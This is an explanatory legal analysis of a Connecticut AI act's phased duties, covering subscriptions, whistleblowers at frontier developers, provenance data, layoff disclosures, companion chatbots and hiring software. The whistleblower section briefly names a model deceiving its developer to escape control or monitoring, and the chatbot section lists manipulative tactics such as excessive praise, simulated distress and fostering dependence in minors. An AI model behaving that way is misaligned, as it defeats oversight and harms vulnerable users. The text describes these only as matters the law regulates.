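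The state's own guidance is unreliable on what changed that day. The Connecticut Attorney General's press release of September 16, *Rights and Requirements Related to New and Updated Privacy Laws* (2026), announced new rights for consumers "beginning October 1, 2026" and listed seven requirements of the act. Only one of the seven, a ban on using AI to discriminate against employees, applied on that date. Five concern children who use chatbots and begin on January 1, 2027. The other is a written notice that employers must give from October 1, 2027. The list doesn't include these later dates, and it omits the act's requirements on subscriptions, whistleblowers, provenance data and layoff notices.

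Some news coverage has the same problem. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026), dated December 3, says the act "went into effect in October" and includes the notices to job applicants among its requirements.

### AI subscriptions

Section 1 applies to anyone, including a small seller, who does business in Connecticut and sells a resident of the state a subscription to "artificial intelligence technology". The Connecticut General Assembly defined that term as any computer system, application or other product that "uses or incorporates" AI, and it defined AI to include systems that generate predictions or recommendations. On a plain reading, the term covers chatbots and also a music service whose software picks the next song.

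The rule doesn't cover company subscriptions, because a consumer has to be an individual. It probably doesn't cover free plans either, unless a court decides that a user's personal data counts as "compensation of any kind".

Before a seller starts or renews a subscription, or collects a fee for one, it must give the consumer a written notice of the key terms and have the consumer's written acceptance of them. For a new subscription, the notice must contain enough information for a reasonable person to decide whether to buy. That includes any limit on the quantity or quality of the service, such as a daily cap on messages, and any limit the seller may impose because of how the consumer behaves. The notice must also disclose whether the seller can reduce or remove features at its discretion.

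Suppose a Connecticut resident buys an image generator plan on September 15, 2026, that costs $20 a month and allows 200 images a month. The seller owes no notice at that point because Section 1 has not yet taken effect. When the plan comes up for renewal on October 15, the seller must meet both conditions before renewing it or charging the next $20, because the act has no exception for existing customers.

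The act's minimum list for renewal notices covers only new or different limits and any new or different power to restrict the service. If the seller cuts the limit to 150 images from October 15, the notice must disclose the new limit. If the limit stays at 200, nothing on the list applies. The seller must still disclose the "key terms and conditions", but could leave out the limit if it does not regard it as a key term. But the seller must tell anyone who subscribes on October 2 about the 200-image limit in writing before they pay.

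The Act is less clear on whether the customer must accept the terms again every month. Section 1 requires that the consumer "has provided" an acceptance, which could include an earlier one. If the customer ticked a box in September beside a full list of terms, and the terms are the same in October, the seller can argue that it already has the required acceptance. That argument fails if the limit has dropped to 150, because the customer accepted different terms in September. On a stricter reading, both conditions apply to each renewal. That would largely end automatic renewal for AI products, because a seller could not charge a customer who ignored the message.

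The type of plan also affects when the seller first has to comply:

| Plan | First event that section 1 covers | What the seller needs |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly, bought September 15, 2026 | Renewal on October 15, 2026 | Renewal notice and acceptance |
| Yearly, paid in full on September 15, 2026 | Renewal on September 15, 2027 | Renewal notice and acceptance |
| Yearly, bought September 15, 2026, paid monthly | Payment on October 15, 2026 | Full notice and acceptance, because the fee is for an initial subscription |
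| Free trial from September 20, 2026, with a first charge on October 4 | Start of the paid plan on October 4, 2026 | Full notice and acceptance |

The act does not define "written". Laws on electronic contracts generally give electronic records the same force as paper, so a ticked box or an email probably counts as written. Sellers also have to check Public Act 26-100, whose rule on AI subscriptions began the same day and may modify this one.

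### Whistleblowers at frontier developers

Section 2 applies to frontier developers. Its threshold of 10^26 computing operations includes those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 3 × 10^25 to refine it would exceed the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The law firm Paul Hastings describes the protected workers as employees of developers that train foundation models, but the threshold excludes smaller developers of such models.

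The rule is less clear for a company that adapts someone else's model. Suppose a small firm fine-tunes a published model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. The definition includes both the "original training" and the firm's own changes, which might make the firm a frontier developer. But the definition also refers to the computing power that a person uses in training a model, and the firm used very little. The second reading is more plausible, because the first would cover almost anyone who modifies a large model.

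**What counts as a catastrophic risk.** The new protection is for employees who report a danger from a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring over 50 people, or in causing property damage or losses above $1 billion. All the harm has to come from a single incident, and the model has to do one of two things in it:

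- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or
- act, without meaningful human oversight, in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

Sixty deaths in 60 unrelated accidents would not meet this definition. Property does not include equity, so even a large fall in share prices does not count. A cyberattack requires both unauthorized access and damage to the integrity or availability of data or a system, so an intrusion in which a model only copied files would have to qualify as theft instead. The definition also excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in similar form, and from lawful activity of the federal government. Section 2 does not define "frontier model," which presumably means a model above the computing threshold.

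Since October 1, a frontier developer cannot "make, adopt, enforce or enter into" a rule, policy or contract that allows it to punish certain whistleblowers. The ban protects all employees for activity that the state's general whistleblower law already protects, such as reporting a suspected violation of law to a public body.

Section 2 gives additional protection to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address particular dangers. These dangers include theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) that causes injury or property damage, and loss of control over a model that causes injury or death. They also include a model's use of deception to escape its developer's control or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The additional protection applies if a covered employee has reasonable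 cause to believe that the issue they reported indicates a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Other employees who notice the same danger, such as salespeople, have only the general protection.

Because the ban applies to rules, policies and contracts, it does not clearly cover a single act of retaliation. If a manager dismissed a safety researcher in anger, the developer could argue that none of its policies allowed the dismissal. The Attorney General could reply that the dismissal enforced an unwritten policy. The ban more clearly covers a confidentiality agreement that lets the developer dismiss staff for raising such dangers. The developer cannot sign a new agreement like this or enforce one from before October.

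**Notice of rights.** Every frontier developer must also use one of two methods to tell covered employees about their rights. It can display a notice in its workplaces at all times, give an equivalent notice to new hires, and send one periodically to remote staff. Or it can send each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and make sure each one acknowledges receiving it. A developer that chose the display had to have it up on October 1, 2026. One using the yearly method might argue that it has until September 30, 2027, to send the first notice, but waiting would be risky because the general duty to provide "clear notice" is already in force.

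Large frontier developers must have their process for anonymous reports in place by January 1, 2027. The process must let the company send updates on its investigation to whoever wrote the report, without learning that person's identity. The company cannot share a report, or the updates on it, with an officer or director whom the report accuses.

The $500 million revenue test for large developers uses "the most recently completed calendar year". Through December 31, 2026, that year is 2025. On January 1, 2027, it becomes 2026. A developer whose revenue first passed $500 million in 2026 therefore becomes a large developer on the day of the deadline, with no extra time to set up the process.

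An employee can use the anonymous process if they believe in good faith that the company has created such a danger. Protection from punishment requires "reasonable cause", a higher standard. A sincere employee with little evidence could file a report and still not qualify for that protection if the company identified them.

**Penalties.** The maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation, or 0.0002% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. If a court counted each employee without a notice as a separate violation, a developer with 400 such employees would face up to $400,000, which is still small for a company of that size. A court order is the stronger remedy. The Attorney General can request one from the superior court in Hartford, and it stays in force while the company appeals. If the state wins, the company must also pay the costs of the investigation, expert witnesses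 and lawyers.

### Provenance data in images, audio and video

Section 15 applies to makers of image, audio and video generators with more than one million monthly users, if consumers in Connecticut can use them for personal purposes. It does not cover chatbots that produce only text, and it exempts government agencies.

Providers close to one million users may disagree with the state about how to count them. The act does not limit the figure to users in Connecticut, so users worldwide apparently count. It also has no rule for products in which making images is only one feature. Suppose a chatbot has 3 million monthly users, of whom 200,000 make images. Section 15 applies if the "system" is the whole chatbot, but not if it is the image generator alone. The act does not provide for averaging across months either, so it is unclear how it treats a service with 1.2 million users in October and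 900,000 in November.

A provider above the threshold must include provenance data when its system creates or materially alters a file. The data must allow a consumer to assess whether the system made or changed the content, and the provider must make them difficult to remove or tamper with. The act does not require a visible label, and people may need special software to read the data.

If a user asks the system to remove a person from a photograph, the provider has to mark the result. Cropping the photograph, brightening it or converting it to another format does not trigger the duty, because these minor edits are not material alterations. Files that the system made before October 1, 2026, apparently need no marking unless someone uses the system to change them substantially after that date.

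Providers must do both tasks only as far as is "commercially and technically reasonable", which the act does not define. These are two separate tests. If a method worked but doubled the cost of generating each image, a provider could argue that it was technically reasonable but not commercially reasonable. No agency has to write regulations on the subject, so providers may not get a firm answer until the Attorney General brings a case.

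The act gives one example of a suitable method for protecting the data, the standard from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The standard is a format for attaching a signed record to a file. The record can show which tool made the file and how the file later changed, and the signature lets software detect tampering. But a person can still lose or remove the record, for instance by taking a screenshot. Providers can also use other methods, such as a watermark hidden in the image. Using the C2PA standard is strong evidence that a provider acted reasonably, but the act does not make it an automatic defense.

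Section 15 has several exceptions. Providers do not have to include information about an identifiable person, so the data need not show who made an image. They can also leave out trade secrets and confidential details of the system's design. The rule does not cover products that offer only video games or interactive experiences, or tools that only enlarge, compress or clean up files.

The exception for sales and licenses between businesses could leave a larger gap. If a company licenses its video model to the maker of an app with 5 million users, the license is exempt, so the model's developer may not have to add provenance data to the app's videos. The app's maker has the duty only if it "creates, codes or otherwise produces" the system, and it could argue that it only built an interface to another company's model. The Attorney General would probably answer that coding the app is enough.

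Another weakness of section 15 is that it does not require social media platforms to keep or display provenance data when users upload a file. Most viewers could therefore see an image without its provenance data, even if the generator attached a complete record.

### Layoff notices

Section 26 depends on a federal law, the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act. According to the Connecticut Department of Labor's *WARN*, the state's instructions for employers, the federal law applies to those with at least 100 full-time workers and requires 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. An employer generally has to give notice in any of these cases:

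- It closes a site or an operating unit, and at least 50 full-time workers lose their jobs.
- It lays off 50 to 499 full-time workers who make up at least 33% of the workforce at one site.
- It lays off 500 or more full-time workers at one site.

A series of smaller layoffs within 90 days can also count if together they reach one of these levels.

Since October 1, an employer that sends such a notice to the Labor Department must also disclose whether the layoffs "are related to" its use of AI or another technological change. The duty depends on the date of the notice, not the date of the layoffs, so an employer that sent notice on September 30 of layoffs at the end of November did not have to make the disclosure.

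Workforce Bulletin's *Connecticut Joins Growing Number of States Regulating Workplace AI* emphasizes that the duty applies to every mass layoff of this kind. An employer therefore has to answer even if technology played no part. The employer does not have to name the technology, say how many jobs it affected or give the answer to the workers.

"Related to" is a broad test. If an insurer closes an office mainly to save rent, but also because software now handles half of the claims, the layoffs are still related to the software. "Another technological change" could include a new conveyor system in a warehouse. Unless the Labor Department's form separates AI from other technological changes, a "yes" would not show whether AI was involved.

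Employers have to answer "in a form and manner prescribed by the Labor Commissioner". On November 27, eight weeks after the duty began, the Connecticut Department of Labor's online instructions had no question about AI. The information employers had to give was the address of the site, the dates of the layoffs, the number of workers, and the names or contact details of certain people. The department's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act (WARN)* had the same list a year earlier. It is unconfirmed whether the department has issued a separate form.

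Lawmakers removed a similar requirement from section 1 but kept this one. An employer could argue that it has no duty until a form exists. The safer reading is that the duty to disclose began on October 1 and the commissioner controls only how employers disclose.

The act requires only a disclosure to the department, which could be a separate document. Two law firms, Mintz (2026) and Paul Hastings, say the WARN notice itself must contain the disclosure. Until the department publishes a form, an employer can reasonably make the disclosure by adding one sentence to its WARN notice.

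It is unconfirmed how many employers have answered the question since October, or whether any has answered yes. One likely early case is the bicycle company Cannondale, which is closing its headquarters in Wilton. Larkin (2026), in *Cannondale to close HQ in Wilton, lay off 143*, reported on October 22 that the company's Dutch parent had informed the Labor Department. WLAD's *Two Connecticut Companies Announce More Than 200 Job Cuts* attributes the closure to a global restructuring that will move North American operations to the West Coast. The same report says S&S Worldwide, an arts and crafts supplier, is cutting 70 jobs in Colchester because of "business circumstances".

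Neither company mentioned AI in its stated reason, but those reasons don't show whether or how the companies answered the state's question. S&S Worldwide may not have had to answer it. Unless the company is closing a site or unit, 70 layoffs require a federal notice only if they make up at least 33% of a site's full-time workforce, which would mean the site has no more than 212 full-time workers.

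New York's experience suggests that few employers will answer yes. Its labor department began asking about AI in layoff notices in 2025, and Giella reports that no notice cited AI in the following year. Yet the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2026 through November, 21% of all the cuts it recorded. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because many announced cuts happen outside New York or are too small to require a notice. Still, zero is hard to explain unless some employers mention AI in their announcements but leave it off the form. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts.

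Connecticut's law has the same weakness, because section 26 does not define "related to" and sets no penalty for answering falsely or not answering. A low number of disclosures would therefore be poor evidence that AI is not causing job losses in the state.

California's test is narrower than Connecticut's. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* explains that employers there will have to make additional disclosures when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect in July 2027. California's labor agency will also have to publish a quarterly summary of these job losses, whereas section 26 does not require Connecticut to publish anything.

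### Discrimination claims

Since October 1, an employer in Connecticut cannot defend itself against a discrimination complaint by citing its use of employment decision technology. Section 13 adds this rule to the state's main employment discrimination statute, which covers race, religion, age, sex, disability and other characteristics. Section 14 adds it to the separate statute on sexual orientation and civil union status.

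The rule applies when someone complains that an employer discriminated in hiring, dismissal, pay or other conditions of work. It doesn't require employers to do anything in advance. Existing exceptions remain, including the one for characteristics that a job genuinely requires.

Sections 13 and 14 probably change the result of few cases, because choosing a biased tool was never an obvious excuse. Mintz describes the change as making it "explicit" that the technology is no defense, which suggests the firm sees it as a clarification. Law and the Workplace's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law* (2026) says employers cannot escape liability by saying they relied on AI. The text leaves open whether the sections cover a decision made in September 2026 that leads to a complaint in November, but this matters little if they only clarify the law.

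The new sentences apply only to employers and their agents. The same statutes prohibit discrimination by employment agencies and labor unions, but lawmakers did not add the rule to those provisions. A staffing agency that screens applicants with software could point to that omission, but it would still need to persuade a court that using the software was ever a defense.

**Evidence of testing.** Both sections allow the state's Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities, or a court, to consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good, recent and broad the tests were, what they showed, and how the employer responded. Paul Hastings expects this evidence to matter mainly in disparate-impact claims, where a practice that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage, even if nobody intended it.

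Suppose a retailer uses software to rank job applications. In a test, the software recommends 30 of 100 men and 18 of 100 women for an interview. The women's rate is 60% of the men's, below the 80% that US regulators use as a rule of thumb for possible bias. The retailer changes the software, and a second test gives a ratio of 95%. If the software later ranks a woman low and she files a complaint, the retailer can present both tests and the correction. If the retailer had seen the 60% result and changed nothing, that result would help her case.

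Good results do not guarantee a win, because the commission or court "may" consider the evidence but does not have to accept it. Law and the Workplace says employers still have an incentive to test and keep records before they start using such software, or to buy products that the developer has already tested. A test from several years ago, or of an older version, would carry less weight because the act lists "recency" among the factors.

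The most likely reason this rule began a year before the notice requirements is that it needs no preparation. Employers were already subject to discrimination law and did not have to write a document, change a hiring process or obtain anything from a software company. The notices that begin on October 1, 2027, require all three, and the developer has much of the information that goes in them but does not have to share it until that day.

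The rule on discrimination claims, in sections 13 and 14, relies on section 7's definition of employment decision technology, which also helps explain why section 7 took effect in October 2026.

Workers and applicants can bring a complaint in which the employer cannot blame its software, but until October 2027 the act does not require anyone to tell them that software took part in the decision. A woman whom the retailer's software ranked low might receive only a standard rejection email, and would have little reason to suspect that software had ranked her.

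## January 1, 2027: rules for AI companion chatbots

The next duties on companies begin on January 1, 2027, when sections 4 to 6 take effect. Large frontier developers must also have an anonymous reporting channel by that date. Sections 4 to 6 regulate "operators", meaning anyone who provides or runs an AI companion for people who use it for personal purposes in Connecticut. They set no minimum number of users and do not exempt free services, so a student who releases a companion app has the same duties as a large company.

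### What counts as an AI companion

The act defines an AI companion as a system with a natural language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". It does not define "relationship". Ropes & Gray's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law Covering Employment, Healthcare and Online Safety* (2026) says the first question for many companies will be whether their chatbot is a companion at all. It distinguishes tools that assist users from systems designed to simulate lasting personal relationships. The act's definition is broader, because it covers what a system is able to do, regardless of what its maker designed it for.

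Six of the seven exceptions are for kinds of product:

| Product | Conditions for the exception | Example that would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Business chatbot | Used only for purposes such as customer service, technical help, internal research, patient care, education or financial services; not marketed to consumers as a companion | A bank's support bot that the bank also advertises as a friend to talk to |
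| Video game chatbot | Replies only about the game; cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a dialogue on unrelated topics | A game character that talks about the player's day at school |
| Voice speaker | Stand-alone device; does not sustain a relationship or produce output likely to cause emotional attachment | The same voice assistant in a phone app |
| School tool | Designed solely for specific curriculum goals; no open-ended companionship | A math tutor that also chats about friendships |
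| Health support | Used solely for treatment support, such as medication reminders; no human-like features; not designed to meet emotional needs | A reminder bot with a face and a personality |
| Narrow tool | Output on one topic or function; main function is not to discuss mental health | A mood diary that talks with users about depression |

The seventh exception protects a company that supplies a model to another business, unless the supplier alone decides how the product reaches its users. If a start-up builds a companion app on a licensed model, the start-up is the operator and the model's developer usually is not.

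Some of the exceptions overlap. The exception for business chatbots includes education, so a tutoring company could try to rely on it without meeting the stricter conditions for school tools. The speaker exception adds little, because the definition already excludes devices that cannot sustain a relationship. The exception for narrow tools probably exempts the most products, from recipe helpers to tax assistants. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* (2026) notes that this exception appears narrower than similar ones in other states, because it may not cover tools that are mainly about mental health.

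A general-purpose chatbot that answers questions, drafts emails and remembers what a user told it last week meets the definition on a plain reading, because its memory lets it resume a personal conversation where the user left off. None of the exceptions fits it well, since people use it for much more than work or study and it has no single topic. The company's best argument is that remembering facts about someone is not a relationship. That argument is reasonable if the chatbot forgets everything when the user closes the window, but weak if users return every evening to talk about their day. Sidley's *Trending Issues in State AI Regulation* likewise predicts that the rules will lead to age limits or significant redesigns for many large language models on the market.

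An airline's customer-service bot is outside the rules if the airline uses it only for customer service and does not market it as a companion, even if the bot has a name, a cheerful manner and a record of the passenger's earlier complaints. The exception probably still applies if a passenger tells the bot about a divorce, because it refers to the business's purposes. The airline would lose the exception if it turned the bot into a travel friend that chats with customers between trips.

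### Duties toward every user

From January 1, an operator cannot offer an AI companion to anyone, adult or child, unless the companion includes a safety protocol. The protocol has three parts:

1. It must use evidence-based methods to detect any message "clearly indicating a risk of suicide, self-harm or imminent physical violence", and include measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging any of these.
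2. After such a message, it must refer the user to suitable mental health resources, including the 988 suicide prevention lifeline.
3. If the user sends another such message after that referral, it must refer them to mental health services in a way that is consistent with clinical best practices.

A user who describes a plan to end their life meets the "clearly" standard and a student who writes that homework is killing them does not, but many real messages fall between the two. The act does not define "evidence-based methods" or "clinical best practices", and the Future of Privacy Forum expects operators to have questions about which detection tools and clinical advice are good enough.

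The third step has no time limit. Someone who received a referral in January and writes again in June should get the second kind of referral, so the operator needs a record of the first. Keeping that record will be difficult for services that don't require an account. The step also has a drafting mistake, because Section 4 defines a mental health service as one "provided by an operator", and an operator is a company or person that runs an AI companion. Read literally, the protocol would have operators refer a person in crisis to another chatbot, but a court would almost certainly read the phrase as ordinary professional care.

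Operators must post the protocol in a prominent place on their websites. This will be the easiest duty for the Attorney General to check on the first day, because it doesn't require testing the chatbot.

Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the companion from claiming to be human or contradicting a notice that it is not. The act has no exception for fiction. If a user asks a chatbot to play a ship's captain and then asks the captain whether he is human, the operator must have taken reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from answering "yes".

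The duty to give notices applies only when the companion would lead a reasonable person to believe they were talking to a human. The operator can keep a written label on screen throughout the conversation. Otherwise, it must give a written or spoken notice at the start of the user's first interaction in any 24-hour period, and repeat it during continuous use at least once an hour for minors and once in every three-hour period for adults. An adult who talks to the chatbot from 6 p.m. until 1 a.m. could get notices at 6, 9 and midnight, and a 15-year-old who talks to it from 4 p.m. until 6:30 p.m. could get them at 4, 5 and 6. The act does not define "continuous", so two 50-minute sessions with a short break between them might require only the first notice.

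The hourly interval depends on the user's actual age, whether or not the operator knows it. An operator that mistakes a 16-year-old for an adult and repeats the notice only every three hours breaks the rule as written. This supports the Future of Privacy Forum's prediction that hourly notices could become the default for everyone. A permanent label is simpler because it satisfies the rule for both age groups, but voice-only companions cannot use one.

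### Additional duties toward users under 18

Section 6 applies when the operator "knows, or has reason to believe" that a user is under 18. It does not require operators to check ages, but they may have to consider clues in the conversation, such as a mention of ninth-grade homework.

For these users, the operator must have measures to prevent the companion from encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, disordered eating, or illegal drinking or drug use. The measures must also prevent romantic, erotic or sexually explicit interaction, and stop the companion from discouraging a minor from seeking help from a licensed professional or an appropriate adult.

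Another part of the section concerns manipulative techniques "intended to extend interaction". It lists eight:

- prompting the minor to use the companion for emotional support or companionship;
- excessive praise;
- imitating a romantic relationship or building a romantic bond;
- simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the minor wants to end a conversation, use the companion less or delete the account;
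- output designed to isolate the minor from family or friends, or to create emotional dependence;
- encouraging the minor to keep information from parents or other trusted adults;
- statements designed to discourage breaks or suggest that the minor should return often; and
- asking for a gift or purchase as the price of keeping the relationship.

Intent will be hard to prove for some of these outputs. A chatbot may call every homework answer brilliant because its developer trained it on users' ratings, not because anyone planned to keep teenagers online longer. Records showing that staff tested how different levels of praise affected time spent in the app would be much stronger evidence of intent. The section also bars "optimizing user engagement in any manner that disregards" the other limits. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks this could extend the rules beyond the listed outputs. If so,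 they might cover design choices such as the timing of notifications.

The measures must "meet or exceed industry standards", but the act does not name a standard or an organization to write one. If most companies used weak filters, an operator could argue that weak filters were the industry standard. Because the duty concerns an operator's measures, one bad reply does not by itself prove a violation.

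The file copy of April 2 had a much stricter test, which would have prohibited operators from offering a companion to minors if it was reasonably foreseeable that the companion was capable of the listed behaviors. A determined teenager can probably get a romantic reply from almost any general-purpose chatbot, so that test might have prevented operators from offering most of these chatbots to minors at all. The Connecticut General Assembly's analysis of the file copy also lists two behaviors that the act does not name: putting agreement with a user's beliefs ahead of accuracy or safety, and giving rewards on an unpredictable schedule to keep the user engaged.

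**Mental health services.** A companion cannot offer these to a minor unless it meets all of the following conditions:

- Its designers made it to deliver mental health services.
- Its developers follow clinical best practices and have made clear who is accountable for any harm.
- The minor and the professional treating them can easily find its functions, limits and privacy policies.
- It states at the start of each interaction that it is not a licensed professional, and nobody markets it as a substitute for one.

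The file copy would also have required peer-reviewed clinical trial data and supervision by a licensed professional. The final conditions are easier to meet, but a general-purpose chatbot still fails the first one. This creates a problem in ordinary conversations, because the definition of mental health services includes "counseling" and "crisis intervention". A chatbot that suggests a breathing exercise to a 15-year-old who says she cannot sleep before exams is probably not counseling her, but weekly conversations about her anxiety are harder to classify.

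**Mistakes about age.** An operator does not violate the rules on behavior if it knew or had reason to believe, "before providing" the companion, that the user was an adult. The better reading of that phrase is that the operator provides the companion anew in each conversation, so it has to consider what it has learned by then. If a 14-year-old gives a false birth date in January and mentions her real age in March, the operator could argue that its January belief still protects it, but then a false birth date would cancel the protections permanently.

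**Parental tools.** Operators must offer minors and their parents tools to manage screen time and account settings. Unlike the act's social media rules for 2028, the chatbot rules do not require parents' consent or a default time limit. They also do not specify whose choice prevails if a parent sets a one-hour limit and the child changes it to four hours.

### Who can sue

Sections 5 and 6 have different enforcement clauses:

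| Wording | Section 5, all users | Section 6, minors |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced "solely by the Attorney General" | Yes | Yes |
| CUTPA's private right of action does not apply | Yes | Not included |
| Nothing in the section creates a private right of action | Yes | Not included |

A parent who wanted to sue under section 6 would point out that lawmakers put all three clauses in section 5 but only one in section 6. Courts often treat such a difference as deliberate. If "solely" were enough to prevent private suits, the other two clauses in section 5 would have no purpose. The Connecticut General Assembly's analysis of the final text also describes the sections differently. It describes the Attorney General as the sole enforcer of all the companion rules, but mentions the lack of a private right of action only for the section 5 rules.

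Even so, the word "solely" is hard to reconcile with a parent's lawsuit. Wiggin and Dana call the usual three clauses a "belt-and-suspenders approach", meaning that they repeat one another, and list section 6 among the provisions that only the Attorney General can enforce. The bill's history supports this view, because Senate Amendment A deleted a provision in the file copy that let minors and parents sue within three years of a violation. A court would probably reject a private suit, although a lawyer could use the missing clauses to argue for one.

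Several summaries that report a right to sue are poor evidence for it because they appear to describe the file copy, an earlier version of the bill. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, says the act allows private suits over minors' use of companions, but also says the Attorney General has exclusive authority over the same rules. Its summary includes monthly updates to whistleblowers, which lawmakers had already removed. Mondaq's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* reports that users and parents can sue, and describes the rules for minors in terms of what a companion "could foreseeably" do, which was the test in the earlier version.

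If a court allowed private suits, a parent could claim the cost of a $20 monthly subscription, or money a child spent to keep a chatbot acting affectionate. Emotional harm alone would not be enough under CUTPA.

### No effect before the date, no cure period after it

Unlike the employment sections, sections 4 to 6 do not take effect until January 1, 2027. An operator without a protocol on December 31, 2026, does not violate them, and the Attorney General cannot use them in 2027 to sue over a conversation from 2026.

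Older laws apply in the meantime. Jacobson's *Old Laws, New Tricks* reports that Attorney General Tong issued an advisory on how existing Connecticut laws apply to AI. A company that falsely sold its chatbot as a human counselor could already face a claim under CUTPA's general ban on deceptive practices.

From January 1, the duties apply to existing users as well as new ones. Operators have no cure period, so the Attorney General can sue over a first violation without giving them time to correct it, but could still choose to send a warning first.

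### Preparations as of early December 2026

No operator is confirmed to have published a protocol specifically for Connecticut or announced changes for its users there. Large companies should be able to build on what they already do for other states. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all 12 state laws it compared require a protocol for users at risk of suicide or self-harm, and that the laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect. An operator that complies with those laws has much of what section 5 requires, but it may need to add detection of imminent violence and the second kind of referral. *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse) reports that a New York law on chatbots and minors also takes effect on January 1, which gives some operators another reason to finish by then.

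The act does not require the Attorney General to issue regulations or guidance on companions, and it is unconfirmed whether the office has published any beyond its September 16 press release. In that release, the Attorney General misdates the chatbot rules and says that companies offering chatbots "to children" must have a self-harm protocol. That description is too narrow, because section 5 requires a protocol for users of every age. A company that admits only adults could wrongly conclude from the release that it does not need one.

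Companies that rely on legal summaries could restrict minors more than the act requires. Tobey and colleagues, lawyers at DLA Piper, wrote in September that Connecticut forbids offering a companion to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot "is capable of" harmful interactions. Their article links to the committee's version of the bill, not the act. An operator that followed their description might ban every teenager in Connecticut, even though the act would allow teenage users if the operator provided adequate safeguards and parental tools.

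## October 1, 2027: notices about AI in hiring and employment decisions

Nine months after the chatbot rules start, employers that use software to help decide whom to hire, promote or dismiss will have to tell the people it assesses. These duties are in Sections 7 to 12, which have been law since October 1, 2026, but they apply only to technology deployed on or after October 1, 2027.

During the year between the two dates, section 7's definition already applies in discrimination complaints. Employers and software companies can sign the contracts that section 8 allows, in which a developer takes over an employer's notice duties. But no employer owes a notice for a decision it makes that year, no developer has to hand over information, and the Attorney General has no violation to pursue.

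Two guides for employers, *Connecticut Passes Law Significantly Regulating Use of AI in Employment* (King and Ray, 2026) and *Connecticut's New AI Law* (Boudjalis, 2026), say the developers' duty begins on October 1, 2026, which is a year too early. That is only the date section 8 takes effect. The duty covers technology that "is deployed in the state on or after October 1, 2027". An employer that wants the information before then needs a contractual right to it.

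### Which software and which decisions count

Employment decision technology processes personal data and uses computation to produce an output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation, that is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision. A factor is substantial if it "meaningfully alters the outcome" of a decision about an individual in the state.

The definition does not mention AI. A simple formula that gives applicants points for each year of experience and rejects everyone below 60 points would qualify. It would qualify even in a spreadsheet, because the exception for spreadsheets, calculators, databases and similar software applies only if they do not make or materially influence a decision. The act also excludes systems that an employer uses only incidentally, and purely descriptive or statistical information that nobody relies on for the decision.

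The law firm Proskauer (2026) expects questions about the phrase "meaningfully alters", which the act does not define. Say an employer receives 200 applications and its software ranks them. If the recruiter reads only the top 20, the ranking has eliminated the other 180 people and clearly altered the outcome. If the recruiter reads all 200 and writes a shortlist before opening the ranking, the ranking probably doesn't alter the outcome. Many employers will fall between these two cases, with a recruiter who reads every application but starts with the highest ranked.

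Workforce Bulletin (2026) says the law does not cover programs that only collect data for decisions by an employer's staff. That is right for a program that only stores applications. But an employer cannot avoid the rules just by having a person make the final choice, because the definition includes recommendations that materially influence that person.

Employers will also find it hard to apply the test to each applicant individually, because they have to give the written notice before the decision, when they cannot yet know whether a score will change the result. In practice, they will probably have to notify everyone the software assesses, including people they would have hired anyway.

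The act covers decisions to hire, promote, discipline or dismiss someone, to renew their employment, or to select them for training or an apprenticeship. It also covers decisions about tenure and the terms, privileges or conditions of employment, which would include pay. It excludes decisions about health and safety, scheduling and planning, or productivity monitoring, and decisions that make only nonmaterial changes to a person's tasks, responsibilities, hours or assignments.

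| What the software does | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks applicants for interviews | Yes | The ranking affects who can get the job |
| Counts the parcels each warehouse worker packs | No | Productivity monitoring |
| Recommends dismissing the slowest packers | Yes | Dismissal |
| Moves a nurse's shift from Monday to Tuesday | No | Scheduling |
| Cuts a nurse's week from 40 hours to 20 | Unclear | Scheduling, but also a material change in working conditions |
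| Finds people whom a recruiter could invite to apply | Probably not | They are not yet applicants |

The parcel examples follow Ropes & Gray's (2026) distinction between managing work and judging people. Under their reading, a dismissal is a covered decision even if it relies on data from monitoring that the act does not cover.

The nurse's shorter week is harder to classify because the exclusion for scheduling does not depend on how much a decision changes. Schwartz's *Connecticut’s AI Responsibility and Transparency Act* (2026) and Fisher Phillips' *Connecticut Employers Need to Prepare for New Workplace AI Law* both list scheduling algorithms among the tools the definition could cover. Given the exclusion, the definition is likely to cover them only when they affect more than the schedule, such as pay or whether someone keeps a job.

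The last example reflects a change in the bill. Holland & Knight's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) describes the earlier version, whose definition included decisions to "recruit" someone. The act does not contain that word, and it requires notices only to employees and applicants.

How far the rules reach beyond Connecticut is also unclear. Proskauer says they apply to employers that accept applications from Connecticut residents. But the written notice is for an "applicant for employment in the state", and "in the state" could describe where the applicant is or where the job is. Either reading covers a Hartford resident who applies for a job in Hartford, but coverage is less certain for a Hartford resident who applies for a job in Boston, or for someone in New York who applies for one in Hartford.

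### What developers must give employers

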